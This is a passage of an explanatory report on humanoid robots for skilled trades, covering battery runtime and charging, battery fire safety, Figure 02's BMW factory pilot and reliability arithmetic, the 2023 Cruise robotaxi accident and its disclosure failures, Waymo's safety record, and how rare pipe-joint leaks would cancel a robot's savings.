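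The outcome changes if power grows faster than mass. Let power rise as total mass to the power *a*, where *a* is greater than 1. Adding battery then increases the stored energy by a fraction 1/*m* per kilogram, and increases the power by a fraction *a*/(*M* + *m*). Runtime stops rising when these two are equal, which gives:

**m = M ÷ (a − 1)**

If *a* is 2, runtime peaks at 8.2 hours with a 50-kilogram battery, and a heavier battery shortens it. If *a* is 1.5, runtime peaks at 11.4 hours with a 100-kilogram battery.

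| Assumption, for an eight-hour shift | Battery | Whole robot |
|---|---|---|
| Power stays at 460 W | 18 kg | 68 kg |
| Power grows in proportion to mass | 21 kg | 71 kg |
| Power grows as mass to the power 1.5 | 25 kg | 75 kg |
| Power grows as mass squared | 36 kg | 86 kg |
| In proportion to mass, battery aged to 80% of capacity | 30 kg | 80 kg |
| In proportion to mass, heavy work doubles the power | 74 kg | 124 kg |

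The measurements suggest that *a* is near 1 for modest additions of weight. The computer uses the same power however heavy the robot is, which lowers *a*, but the heating of the motor windings rises with the square of the load, which raises it. With *a* near 1, about 21 kilograms is a fair estimate for light work with a new battery.

Ordinary batteries could therefore run a humanoid for eight hours. Under these assumptions, it would carry about 10 kilograms more battery than Figure 03, which could take up half of the 20-kilogram payload unless Figure strengthened the legs and joints. Strengthening them would also add weight. If every extra kilogram of battery required 300 grams of additional frame and motor, the battery would have to weigh about 23 kilograms.

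The kind of work matters much more than the exact value of *a*. If heavy work doubles the power a robot draws, as Atlas's two runtimes imply, the battery would weigh more than the rest of the robot (last row of the table). No designer would build that, so a robot that does heavy trade work all day has to recharge or swap batteries partway through.

### Swapping, charging and spare robots

Charging breaks raise the cost of a robot's work. In the earlier example of a $100,000 robot scheduled for 4,000 hours a year, each human-equivalent hour cost $66. If the robot has to stop for 70 minutes after every five hours of work, and its supervisor is still paid during the break, the cost rises to about $82. If it can work only two hours between charges, the cost rises to about $105.

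Swapping batteries removes nearly all of this penalty. Atlas walks to a station and exchanges its own battery in three minutes, which would add only about $1 to the $66. Since a battery charges in an hour and a half and lasts at least two hours, one spare set per robot is enough. Galbot's S1, a heavy-duty factory robot rated for up to eight hours, also changes its own battery. Gonzales (2026) reports in *Galbot’s S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours* that CATL says it already uses the S1 on its production lines. UBTECH demonstrated self-swapping with the Walker S2, the model before the S3. Shaik (2026) describes in *Samsung's humanoid robot could self-swap its dual batteries* an unconfirmed report of a Samsung humanoid that exchanges its two packs in ten minutes.

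Figure instead made the battery casing part of the torso's structure, which saves weight and space, and gave the robot wireless charging. A structural battery is harder to remove in the middle of a shift, so by saving weight like this, Figure may have given up the easiest way to extend the working day.

A second robot could also take over while the first one charges. In the example, this would add $43,333 a year in purchase and maintenance, again bringing the cost to about $105 per human-equivalent hour if each robot ran for two hours at a time. A spare battery would be far cheaper. At about $115 per kWh, the price that Live in the Future cites for conventional lithium-ion packs, 2.3 kWh would cost $265. Robot batteries cost more because makers have to spread their costs over small, customised orders (Huang, 2026, *EV batteries cannot simply power humanoid robots*). But even at ten times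 the price, a spare that lasted three years would add less than $1 per human-equivalent hour.

Agility Robotics is relying on very fast charging. An earlier version of Digit ran for up to four hours, according to MHL News' *Humanoid Warehouse Robot*, whereas Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes and then charges for nine minutes. The company expects Digit 5 to work more than 20 hours a day. The previous model was limited to 16 because it worked for only two minutes per minute of charging. Agility plans early trials of Digit 5 in the first half of 2027.

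To work ten minutes for each minute of charging, a robot needs a charger that supplies ten times its average power. A robot that uses 460 watts would need 4.6 kilowatts, and Digit 5 would probably need more, since it is twice as heavy as Figure 03. An ordinary American 15-amp circuit supplies at most 1.8 kilowatts. A warehouse can install a stronger supply once and use it for years, but a contractor would have to arrange one at every site.

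Frequent charging also wears batteries out. Digit 5 would charge 13 or 14 times in a 20-hour working day. At that rate, a battery that lasts 3,000 charges, the figure UBTECH gives for the Walker S3, would reach its limit in about seven months. Agility's supplier, Nyobolt, promises a long life for its batteries, but the two companies published neither the batteries' capacity nor the number of charges they can take, according to IT之家's *充电9分钟工作90分钟，人形机器人要忙起来了* (2026).

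In a warehouse, even shorter charges can help. *Frequent dwell charging cuts robot battery weight* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises an argument by Ben Waters, who runs a wireless-charging company, that robots can top up during the ten-second pauses in their work and so need not carry a battery big enough for a whole shift. This depends on the robot returning to the same few spots all day, which a robot plumber would not do.

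### Wheels and cables

Wheels save energy on flat floors. Ning and colleagues' robot used 22% to 36% less power when it rolled with straight knees than when it walked at the same speed. That helps a robot that carries boxes across a warehouse, but a tradesperson spends much of the day working in one place, where wheels save little.

Stairs are the bigger objection to wheels. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, class wheeled humanoids as unable to cope with them. A robot that can switch between wheels and feet may avoid this problem. Ning and colleagues' machine climbed stairs on its feet and changed form in about two seconds, but it failed three of 30 attempts to go from wheels to feet while carrying its own weight. The causes included loose screws and overheating.

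A power cable would remove the runtime limit. Figure 03's average draw is about a quarter of what an American 15-amp circuit can supply, and a small onboard battery could handle bursts of higher demand. Plugging in would suit a robot that spends two hours at one wall, but a trailing cable gets in the way when the robot climbs stairs or shares a corridor with other workers. Electricians also often start a job by switching the power off.

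### Better cells

Several companies hope to solve the problem with solid-state batteries, which replace the liquid in a lithium-ion cell with a solid and can store more energy in the same weight or space. The Chinese battery maker Sunwoda has shown a cell that stores 400 Wh/kg and lasts 1,200 charges, with mass production planned for 2026, according to S&P Global. If a finished pack kept three quarters of that energy density, or 300 Wh/kg, an eight-hour shift would need about 12.5 kilograms of battery, assuming power use grows with the robot's mass. That is only slightly more than Figure 03's current pack is assumed to weigh.

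The battery's size also matters because it has to fit inside the torso. Scientific American's *Can QuantumScape and Factorial Energy mass produce solid state batteries* gives 844 watt-hours per litre for QuantumScape's cell and 748 for Factorial's. At the higher density, the cells in a 4.3 kWh battery for a robot that runs for eight hours would take up about five litres.

Samsung SDI, Samsung's battery company, claims that its solid-state battery will run a humanoid for eight hours, twice as long as current batteries. Live in the Future reports that mass production is due to begin in the second half of 2027. The first robots to use solid-state batteries have gained less runtime. TrendForce lists three Chinese models, including Xpeng's IRON, and says only that they run for more than four hours, which makers already claim for lithium-ion robots such as Figure 03.

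Humanoids are a better early market for these cells than cars because each robot needs far fewer of them. Gasgoo's *Will Robots Be the First to Sample Solid-State Batteries?* puts a humanoid's battery at roughly 2 kWh and an electric car's at 60 to 100 kWh, and argues that robot makers can therefore accept cells that cost three to five times as much. At four times the $115 per kWh quoted above, Figure 03's battery would cost about $1,060, less than 1% of the robot's estimated price. Production capacity need not be a serious obstacle either, since Sunwoda's planned 0.2 gigawatt-hour pilot line could supply about 87,000 batteries of Figure 03's size.

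Ko Young-seok, an executive at the Korean battery maker SK On, was more cautious. He said in July 2026 that solid-state batteries can be valuable in robots that need long runtimes, but that buyers will compare their total cost with cheaper approaches such as swapping. TechRadar estimates that they cost about four times as much to manufacture as lithium-ion batteries. Paying four times as much for a longer-lasting battery makes little sense in a factory, where a robot can change its battery in three minutes. It makes more sense where someone would have to carry spare batteries upstairs.

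### Fire

A lithium-ion cell that is crushed, overcharged or badly made can go into thermal runaway, heating itself faster than it can cool down, and may then ignite the cells next to it. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy that sells battery testing, warns that humanoids will bring some of the largest batteries people have ever had near them indoors. Two American safety standards, UL 2743 and NFPA 855, set the threshold for a large battery, a kind usually limited to commercial and industrial use, at 1 kWh. Figure 03's battery holds more than twice that, and an eight-hour version would hold more than four times that.

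Exponent mainly compares robots with electric bikes and scooters, which spread faster than the rules for them and caused fatal fires. In some early models, a fault in one cell spread rapidly through the whole battery. Water getting inside was a leading cause of failures, which is worrying for a robot that mends pipes. Boston Dynamics rates Atlas IP67, meaning it keeps out dust and survives brief immersion in water.

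Figure designed its battery so that if one cell fails, no flames leave the pack. An insulating compound slows the spread of heat between cells, and a flame arrestor in the vent lets gas out but stops fire. In a test Figure published, engineers heated one cell until it went into thermal runaway, and no flame left the pack. Figure also says the battery survives a one-metre drop onto concrete from any angle. That is roughly the height of a humanoid's torso, so the claim covers a fall on a level floor but not one from a scaffold or down stairs.

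The battery is meant to meet UN 38.3, a standard for transporting lithium batteries, and UL 2271, a standard for batteries in light electric vehicles such as e-bikes. No standard for humanoid batteries existed, so Figure worked with an accredited laboratory to adapt UL 2271, which involves 23 main tests. The company describes the battery both as "in process" of certification and as certified, so its status is unclear.

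Even when a battery is certified, it remains unclear where people may charge it. Exponent notes that regulators have not decided what a home needs beyond an ordinary socket to charge a large robot safely, or how a business should manage the danger of charging many robots together. A contractor who keeps four spare batteries in a van would face the same danger on a smaller scale.

### A site with stairs and little power

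A robot might have to help replace the pipes on the third floor of a building that has no lift and only a few temporary sockets. Ordinary wheels can't climb the stairs, and the sockets can't supply enough power for nine-minute charging. Solid-state batteries would help, but few robots have them yet. The remaining option is a legged robot with a removable battery, one spare, and a slow charger on the same floor.

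If heavy work doubles the robot's power to 920 watts, a 2.3 kWh battery lasts two and a half hours. The spare charges in about 70 minutes at 2 kilowatts, or about an hour and a half from a weaker socket, so it is ready before the battery in use runs out. Where there is no electricity, the day's work would need 7.4 kWh, or four batteries including the one in the robot. Somebody would have to carry up the three spares, which together would weigh about 35 kilograms.

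A plumber who is already in the room can change the robot's battery in a minute or two. A robot working alone would need a swapping station like Atlas's, which a contractor would have to carry in and set up for each job. For heavy drilling, a stand that holds the drill against the ceiling would take the weight off the robot's arms. This would save battery and keep the shoulder motors cool, but the contractor would have to carry in the stand too.

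## Figure 02 at BMW: what eleven months of factory work showed

In 2025, the humanoid robot Figure 02, the model before Figure 03, loaded metal parts for welding at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It is one of the few humanoids with a public record of doing the same job for months. According to BMW Group, it stood about 170 centimetres tall, weighed 70 kilograms and could carry 20 kilograms.

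BMW and Figure announced their agreement in January 2024 (*BMW Plant Spartanburg to use Figure end-to-end AI robot*, Paul Tan's Automotive News, 2024). A trial of several weeks followed that summer. The robots then spent most of 2025 at the Spartanburg plant, ten months by BMW's count and eleven by Figure's. In November, Figure published its results and retired the model.

### Three sheets of metal

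The robot's job was to take three different pieces of sheet metal out of their containers and set them in a welding fixture, a frame that holds them in position. People normally do this loading. Each part had to land within 5 millimetres of its correct position, and the robot had two seconds to place it. Conventional robot arms then welded the parts together and passed them to the main line.

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of runtime (here meaning total running time, not time per battery charge), more than 90,000 parts loaded and a contribution to more than 30,000 BMW X3s. It also lists the targets:

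- a full cycle of 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading
- all three parts correctly placed in over 99% of cycles per shift
- no interventions during a shift

Figure did not publish the robots' results on any of these measures, as Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) also points out. The company reports "minimal hardware failures" but gives no failure count, repair times or costs. BMW says the project delivered "measurable added value" but does not quantify it.

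### What the totals imply

At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles, which matches the number of cars. The 1,250 hours of runtime average 150 seconds per cycle, nearly twice the target.

The robots may still have met the target, because runtime could include waiting for parts, for the welding robots to finish or for the line to restart. If every cycle took 84 seconds, loading would fill 700 of the 1,250 hours, and the robots would have spent the other 550 waiting. The published totals would also fit if the robots had spent some of those 550 hours on slow cycles and second attempts.

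The 1,250 hours also represent less working time than "eleven months" suggests. Figure says it ran ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, and at that rate 1,250 hours takes 25 weeks. This agrees with the "six months of daily runtime" Figure mentions, so installation, testing and stoppages probably account for the rest of the eleven months. Assembly Magazine reports that two robots took part. If Figure added their hours together, they averaged about 625 hours each.

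Even so, this is much stronger evidence than a demonstration video. BMW Group says movements trained in the laboratory carried over to stable shift work faster than it had expected. If the robots did meet the 84-second target, they were fast enough for a working car line, whereas Epoch AI found that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people.

### Four failed cycles a shift

A ten-hour shift of 84-second cycles contains about 429 cycles, so a robot with a 99% success rate would fail about four times a shift, and about 300 times over 30,000 cycles. A cycle counts as a success only if all three parts are in place, so the robot would have to place each part correctly about 99.7% of the time to reach 99%.

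At a success rate of exactly 99%, only about one shift in 75 would pass without a failed cycle. To meet the target of no interventions at that rate, the robot would have to detect and correct nearly all of its own mistakes. If it couldn't, it would need a success rate of about 99.8% just to average one failure a shift.

Failures limit how many robots one person can look after. The cost example at the start had one person watching five robots. At a 99% success rate, five robots on this task would have a failed cycle about every 28 minutes. One person can manage that if the robots stand side by side and each problem takes a minute to fix, but not if they are in five buildings.

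### The forearm

The forearm failed more often than any other part. Figure says it was hard to design because of tight packaging, heat and the need for three degrees of freedom, which let the wrist bend, tilt and twist. Motors in such a small space heat the electronics next to them and leave little room for air or metal to carry the heat away.

In Figure 02, a circuit board in the forearm relayed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors, and some of the cables moved with the joint. A cable that bends thousands of times a day can crack inside or work loose from its connector, as happened in the legs of Agility's Digit. Figure does not say whether the board, the cables or something else failed, but it eliminated the board and the moving cables in Figure 03, where each wrist motor's controller communicates directly with the main computer.

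Removing parts is a good way to improve a robot's reliability, because if any one part's failure stops the robot, the failure rates of the parts add up. According to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, Figure equates 100,000 robots with 3 million actuators (the motor units that drive the joints), or 30 per robot. For a robot to average 2,000 hours between actuator failures, each actuator would have to average 60,000 hours, which is almost seven years of continuous running.

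The rest of the robot seems to have held up better than the forearm, which Figure names as the main problem. The robots took about 1.2 million steps over more than 200 miles, which is encouraging for the durability of legs, at least on a flat factory floor.

### Why the time between failures decides the cost

Engineers measure reliability by the mean time between failures, or MTBF:

**MTBF = total running hours ÷ number of failures**

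If breakdowns are the only reason a robot stops, its uptime follows from the MTBF and the average time each breakdown keeps it out of service:

**Uptime = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + hours lost per failure)**

Frequent breakdowns add repair bills and reduce the work a robot does. The next table shows both effects for the earlier $100,000 robot, which lasts three years, works at a third of human speed and is scheduled for 4,000 hours a year. It assumes that each breakdown costs $1,500 and stops the robot for 16 scheduled hours. These figures replace the earlier allowances for maintenance and uptime.

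| MTBF | Breakdowns a year | Uptime | Yearly repairs | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 34 | 86% | $51,700 | $102 |
| 500 hours | 8 | 97% | $11,600 | $60 |
| 2,000 hours | 2 | 99% | $3,000 | $52 |

Raising the mean time between failures from 100 to 500 hours saves $42 per human-equivalent hour, while raising it from 500 to 2,000 hours saves only another $8. A robot maker therefore gains most by eliminating faults that happen every few weeks, such as a forearm that keeps overheating. After that, the robot's speed matters more than further gains in reliability.

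Repairs are likely to cost more away from a factory. If a technician has to drive to the site, a breakdown might cost $3,000 and put the robot out of service for three two-shift days, or 48 scheduled hours. With an MTBF of 500 hours, each human-equivalent hour would then cost $72 instead of $60.

### What 1,250 hours can show about a machine meant to last years

A pilot of this length is useful for finding common faults. This one exposed the forearm problem, and Figure changed the design before building the next model in larger numbers. The pilot also showed that the robots could keep doing one task for months, which short trials can't.

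A run of 1,250 hours is too short to establish high reliability. If breakdowns happen at random and at a steady rate, 1,250 hours without one would show with 95% confidence only that the mean time between failures (MTBF) was above about 420 hours. Figure's robots did have failures. If there were five, a number chosen for illustration, the best estimate of the MTBF would be 250 hours, and the true value could plausibly be as low as 120.

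More robots would solve this part of the problem quickly. Showing an MTBF of at least 2,000 hours with the same confidence takes about 6,000 robot-hours without a failure, which 100 robots could accumulate by running for 60 hours each.

But a large fleet can't speed up the discovery of wear, because gears, bearings, cables and batteries deteriorate as each robot is used. A robot may run well for its first thousand hours and then start to break down more often. The robot in the table would run for more than 10,000 hours over three years, and somebody has to run at least a few robots that long to learn how they behave by then. The BMW robots ran for about an eighth of that time in total, and each one may have run for only a sixteenth.

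Some of the testing has to start again with each new model. Figure 03 has different wrist electronics and new hands with touch sensors and palm cameras, so Figure 02's hours at Spartanburg are weak evidence of how long those parts will last. The company retired Figure 02 about 15 months after the first BMW trial. If a buyer had to replace a $100,000 robot that soon, the cost in the original example would rise from $66 per human-equivalent hour to about $108. Replacement should slow as designs mature, and a company that rents out its robots, as Agility does, bears the risk of early replacement itself.

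### Figure 03 returns to Spartanburg

In June 2026 BMW and Figure began a second project at the plant, this time in logistics. Parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and Figure 03 puts them into a trolley in the order the assembly line will need them, as Torka explains in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. The robot then pulls the trolley to a collection point, and an automated vehicle takes it to the line.

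The new task is harder than loading sheet metal. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* explains that parts may shift or turn in transit or lie partly hidden, so the robot has to look at each one and adjust its movements. It also has to handle parts with both hands while moving its feet. The task tests whether the robot can cope with variation, which matters more for trade work than another year of placing the same three parts.

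Figure calls the work a "first demonstration" and gives no performance figures. BMW told Automotive Logistics that it was still validating the application and gave no target for the number of robots. Each robot works for four to five hours, close to the runtime Figure claims, and another can take over while it charges.

Reporters who visited in June saw slow, stiff movements, according to The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article. Ulrich Wieland, who runs logistics at the plant, told them the robots were "still slower than humans" but "advancing fast". Both claims are believable, given the slow movements the reporters saw and the robots' progress within a year from a repetitive task to a much more varied one.

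Ben Armstrong, who heads the Industrial Performance Center at MIT, doubts that humanoids are the right tool for sorting parts, calling them "a million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". Simpler machines can often do such work for less. His objection is serious in a car plant, where the company can rearrange the process around a cheaper machine. It is weaker in an old house, because nobody will install a fixed robot arm to repair one pipe. If humanoids become reliable, the trades may need their flexibility more than factories do.

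### The trial in Leipzig

BMW's European trial uses a different robot, AEON, made by the robotics division of the Swedish technology company Hexagon. AEON has a human-like upper body, but BMW Group says its legs move on wheels, at up to 2.5 metres per second. It weighs 60 kilograms and can carry different hands, grippers or scanning tools.

BMW first assesses a robot on paper, then tests it in a laboratory on real factory tasks, then tries it briefly in a plant before starting a pilot. Hexagon presented its AEON robot in June 2025, and BMW first tried it in Leipzig that December. The next test phase began in June 2026, with BMW already preparing for wider use, according to Freie Presse's *BMW erprobt humanoide Roboter in Produktion* (2026). BMW plans to use AEON in battery assembly and in making exterior parts.

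By September BMW was also training humanoids at its plant in Landshut, where employees demonstrate tasks in motion-capture suits and sensor gloves. Automotive Business' *BMW é mais uma alemã que aposta na manufatura robotizada* (2026) describes this as part of the preparation for the pilots in Leipzig and Spartanburg. It does not report success rates or breakdowns for either pilot. The training should help with new tasks, but BMW will learn how the robots wear only by keeping them in service.

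### What a plumbing job would add

BMW chose the Spartanburg body shop because it was already highly automated. Transport robots delivered almost all the material, and the staff had long experience of fitting new machines into production. Figure built tools to calibrate its robots on site so that they would perform alike, since two robots running the same software can still differ slightly in their joints and cameras. A contractor would need to check that calibration after a robot had been jolted around in a van.

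Plumbing would also put more strain on the part that failed most at BMW. Tightening a fitting or driving a screw loads the wrist directly, and a fitting that needs twice the turning force produces four times the heat in the motor's windings. Water and concrete dust could also get into the joints, and sealing the joints makes them harder to cool.

When a robot stops at a factory station, a person or a spare robot can take over the loading. A small plumbing firm probably won't have a spare robot. If its only robot breaks down with the water off and the pipe open, a plumber has to finish the job by hand, so the firm must still have a plumber available.

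Mistakes are also harder to catch in the skilled trades. Sensors on a factory welding fixture can usually detect a missing or misplaced part before the weld makes the error permanent. A pipe joint that looks sound may start to leak weeks later, after someone has closed up the wall.

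## The Cruise accident and a leaking pipe: the cost of failures that cannot be undone

No restart or software update can undo the damage from a leak inside a finished wall. By the time anyone notices a stain, the water has damaged the floor, and the repair can cost more than a robot saved on thousands of good pipe joints. The best-documented irreversible failure in robotics happened in October 2023, when a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her under the car. Within a month Cruise had taken all its driverless cars out of service, and 14 months after the accident GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

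### Nine seconds in San Francisco

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the accident from two documents that Cruise commissioned, a law firm's report and a technical analysis. At about 9:30 p.m., the empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light changed, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A pedestrian stepped into it against the signal, crossed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

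The Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. Koopman points out that California's traffic rules require drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian met, but the Cruise software did not consider that they might collide |
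| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software lost track of her, and afterwards detected her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She entered the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software ordered the car to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hit her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then ran over her |
| +1.78 | The car stopped |
| +1.83 | The car moved off again with her underneath |
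| +8.8 | The car stopped for good, about 20 feet further on |

The *Consent Order*, a 2024 settlement between Cruise and the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), records that the car braked but could not avoid her. According to the technical analysis, however, it would have missed her completely if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane. The Nissan's driver, who fled, caused the emergency, but the Cruise car had a chance to avoid making it worse.

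The dragging was a separate error. After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car in place or made it pull over, depending on the kind of impact. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software classified this one as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over. It could have dragged her for up to 100 feet, and it stopped earlier only because a wheel was spinning against her body, which the software registered as a problem with the car's movement. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

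The technical analysis found no hardware or software failure in the usual sense. The car responded as programmed, but its software had misidentified the collision. Better parts would have prevented the overheating and loose cables that stopped Figure's and Agility's robots, but they would not have prevented this error.

Human supervision did not prevent it either. Remote staff were connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over, having waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. Koopman argues that it should have waited for the remote staff, even if that meant blocking traffic, and suggests that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged a design that moves without waiting. Similarly, one person watching five trade robots can rescue a robot that stops and signals for help, but can't react in time to prevent damage that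 takes two seconds.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise met regulators the next day. By then more than 100 people at the company, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging. Staff showed San Francisco officials the full video and discussed it with them. In a video call with NHTSA, technical problems cut off the part that showed the dragging, and nobody mentioned it.

Cruise gave NHTSA the video later that day, but left the dragging out of both its written report and a follow-up report on 11 October. It first described the dragging in a report to the agency in early November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said Cruise had also failed to disclose the dragging at their meeting.

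It is harder to tell whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone. Its lawyers at Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and reviewed over 200,000 documents. According to Cruise's summary, they found that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive regulators in the spoken briefings. Smith (2024) cautions that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. Cruise later admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission doesn't contradict the lawyers' finding about the briefings, because it concerned the written report.

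### What the accident cost, and what the silence cost

| Consequence | Size | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with the pedestrian | $8 million | Her injuries |
| Recall, November 2023 | 950 copies of the driving system | The faulty response to a collision |
| Loss of driverless permits, October 2023 | All driverless cars in California | Both |
| State utilities commission penalty, 2024 | $112,500 | Withheld information |
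| NHTSA penalty, 2024 | $1.5 million | Incomplete reports |
| Federal criminal fine, 2024 | $500,000 | A false report |

The settlement figure comes from SFist (2024). Claims Journal (2024) reports that the state penalty was the legal maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days Cruise withheld information. All three penalties, about $2.1 million together, were for Cruise's disclosures, not for the accident.

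Losing the permits did far more damage. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two main reasons for the suspension, that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Koopman argues that the mishandled disclosure, more than the accident, was the main reason Cruise had to shut down. That seems likely, but Cruise might have lost the permits even if it had been honest. On 16 October, before the suspension, NHTSA had opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians, after two crash reports and two further reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

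The chief executive resigned, ten other employees involved in the briefings left, and Cruise cut 24% of its workforce. In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding robotaxi development, which it expected to save more than $1 billion a year (GM, 2024). By then it had put more than $10 billion into Cruise (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise’s robotaxi development*). The following month, GM reported a further $0.5 billion in charges from ending the funding (GM, 2025).

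The $10 billion was not all the cost of one accident. GM blamed its retreat from robotaxis on the time and money needed to expand and on growing competition, and did not mention the accident. But ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* reports that GM had already cut its spending on Cruise after the crash. The accident also kept Cruise's cars off the road while its main competitor was expanding, which made the business harder to justify.

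The settlement and penalties add up to about $10 million, or a thousandth of what GM had invested. A robot maker therefore has to worry about more than the direct cost of a failure. If one plumber floods a flat, other plumbers can go on working, but if a software fault causes a robot to flood one, every robot with the same software may have the fault, and a regulator or an insurer may want all of them to stop. In its recall report, Cruise estimated that all 950 systems were defective.

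### How Waymo got past the barrier

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has shown that a company can overcome this barrier. In February 2023, Waymo (2023) reported on its first million miles with no one at the wheel. By June 2026 it had driven 270 million. In its latest analysis, which covers five metropolitan areas, Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

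The 82% reduction implies that Waymo cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026, a difference of 841. That is roughly one injury crash every 1.5 million miles, compared with one every 260,000 miles for human drivers. Waymo cars also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, the kind that led to Cruise's downfall.

Waymo's business grew along with its safety record. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates from state data that Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September 2026. Its cars drive nearly half of their miles there without a passenger, so even a very safe robot can have a utilisation problem.

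In each new city, Waymo first drives with a specialist in the car, then carries only employees, then people from a waiting list, and finally anyone with the app. In Houston, people on the waiting list got access in February 2026 and everyone else in August. Denver, San Diego and Tampa moved much faster. Waymo was still preparing to drive there without a specialist in July, and by early September it was opening all three cities to the public, which brought its total to 14, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

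All this takes a lot of money. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and had just borrowed $5 billion to expand. Waymo may already be affecting human drivers. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes data showing that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived, although other causes may have contributed.

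This is the best evidence that trade robots could also become safer than people and then spread quickly. Two differences suggest that progress in the trades will be slower. Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), whereas nobody has mapped the pipes in most old houses. A car crash is also obvious at once, so every mile driven quickly provides evidence about safety, but a bad pipe joint can take months to leak.

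### How many leaks cancel the saving

Suppose a robot makes pipe joints for $5 less than a plumber, and a hidden leak costs $15,000. Both figures are illustrative. The robot saves $15,000 over 3,000 joints, so one extra leak in that number cancels the whole saving:

**Tolerable excess failure rate = saving per joint ÷ cost of one failure**

The rate is an "excess" because plumbers' joints leak too. If one in 5,000 of a plumber's joints leaked, up to one in 1,875 of the robot's could leak before the robot lost money (1/5,000 + 1/3,000). If none of the plumber's joints leaked, the limit would be one in 3,000.

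A 99% success rate, Figure's target at BMW, is far too low for pipe joints. If 1% of a robot's joints had hidden leaks and a plumber's had none, the leaks would cost an average of $150 per joint, while using the robot would save only $5. Even at 99.9%, the robot would lose an average of $10 per joint.

The $15,000 is close to what insurers pay for water damage. Between 2018 and 2022, the average American home-insurance claim was roughly $14,000 for water damage and freezing, and roughly $84,000 for fire and lightning. Repair costs have risen since, so both averages are probably higher now. At $14,000 per leak, the tolerable excess is one leak in 2,800 joints. A leak on the upper floors of an apartment block could cost many times more.

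Electrical work has a larger possible loss and a smaller saving. A loose connection can heat up whenever current flows through it and eventually start a fire. If an electrician costs $43 an hour, a two-minute connection costs $1.43 in labor, and a robot might save $1 of that. An $84,000 fire would then cancel the savings from 84,000 connections. Most bad connections never cause a fire. If one in 100 did, the robot would break even when it made one more bad connection than the electrician in every 840.

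Property claims also leave out the worst outcomes. An $8 million settlement like Cruise's would cancel the $5 saved on each of 1.6 million pipe joints.

### Proving that a robot is reliable enough

Before a contractor can rely on a robot with a one-in-3,000 limit, somebody has to show that it meets the limit. If a robot's true leak rate is *p*, its chance of making *n* joints without a leak is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. At a rate of one in 3,000, that chance falls to 5% after about 9,000 joints. A run of 9,000 good joints therefore shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 3,000. Statisticians use a convenient shortcut:

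**Trials needed without a failure ≈ 3 ÷ failure rate**

A single leak during the test raises the number of joints needed to rule out a bad robot from about 9,000 to about 14,200, though the leak alone does not mean that the robot is bad.

| Failure | Saving per connection | Tolerable excess | Connections needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 hidden leak | $5 | 1 in 3,000 | 9,000 |
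| $14,000 hidden leak | $5 | 1 in 2,800 | 8,400 |
| $15,000 leak, with a test that catches 95% of faults | $5 | 1 in 150 | 450 |
| $84,000 electrical fire | $1 | 1 in 84,000 | 250,000 |

The last column assumes that a tradesperson never makes the mistake, so it is on the strict side.

A hundred robots that each made 20 joints a day would finish 9,000 joints in less than a week. But slow leaks, like mechanical wear, take time to appear however many robots there are. The joints would also need to cover the range of pipes, fittings and awkward corners found in real buildings, because identical joints made on a workbench would be little guide to joints on a corroded pipe behind a boiler.

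Rare software faults are harder to find by testing. Cruise estimated that a dangerous collision like the one in San Francisco could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ruling out such a fault takes 30 million miles at the higher rate and 300 million at the lower, which is more than the 270 million in Waymo's analysis. Companies therefore also use simulation and stage rare situations. Cruise based its estimate on simulations and old driving data, but only after the accident.

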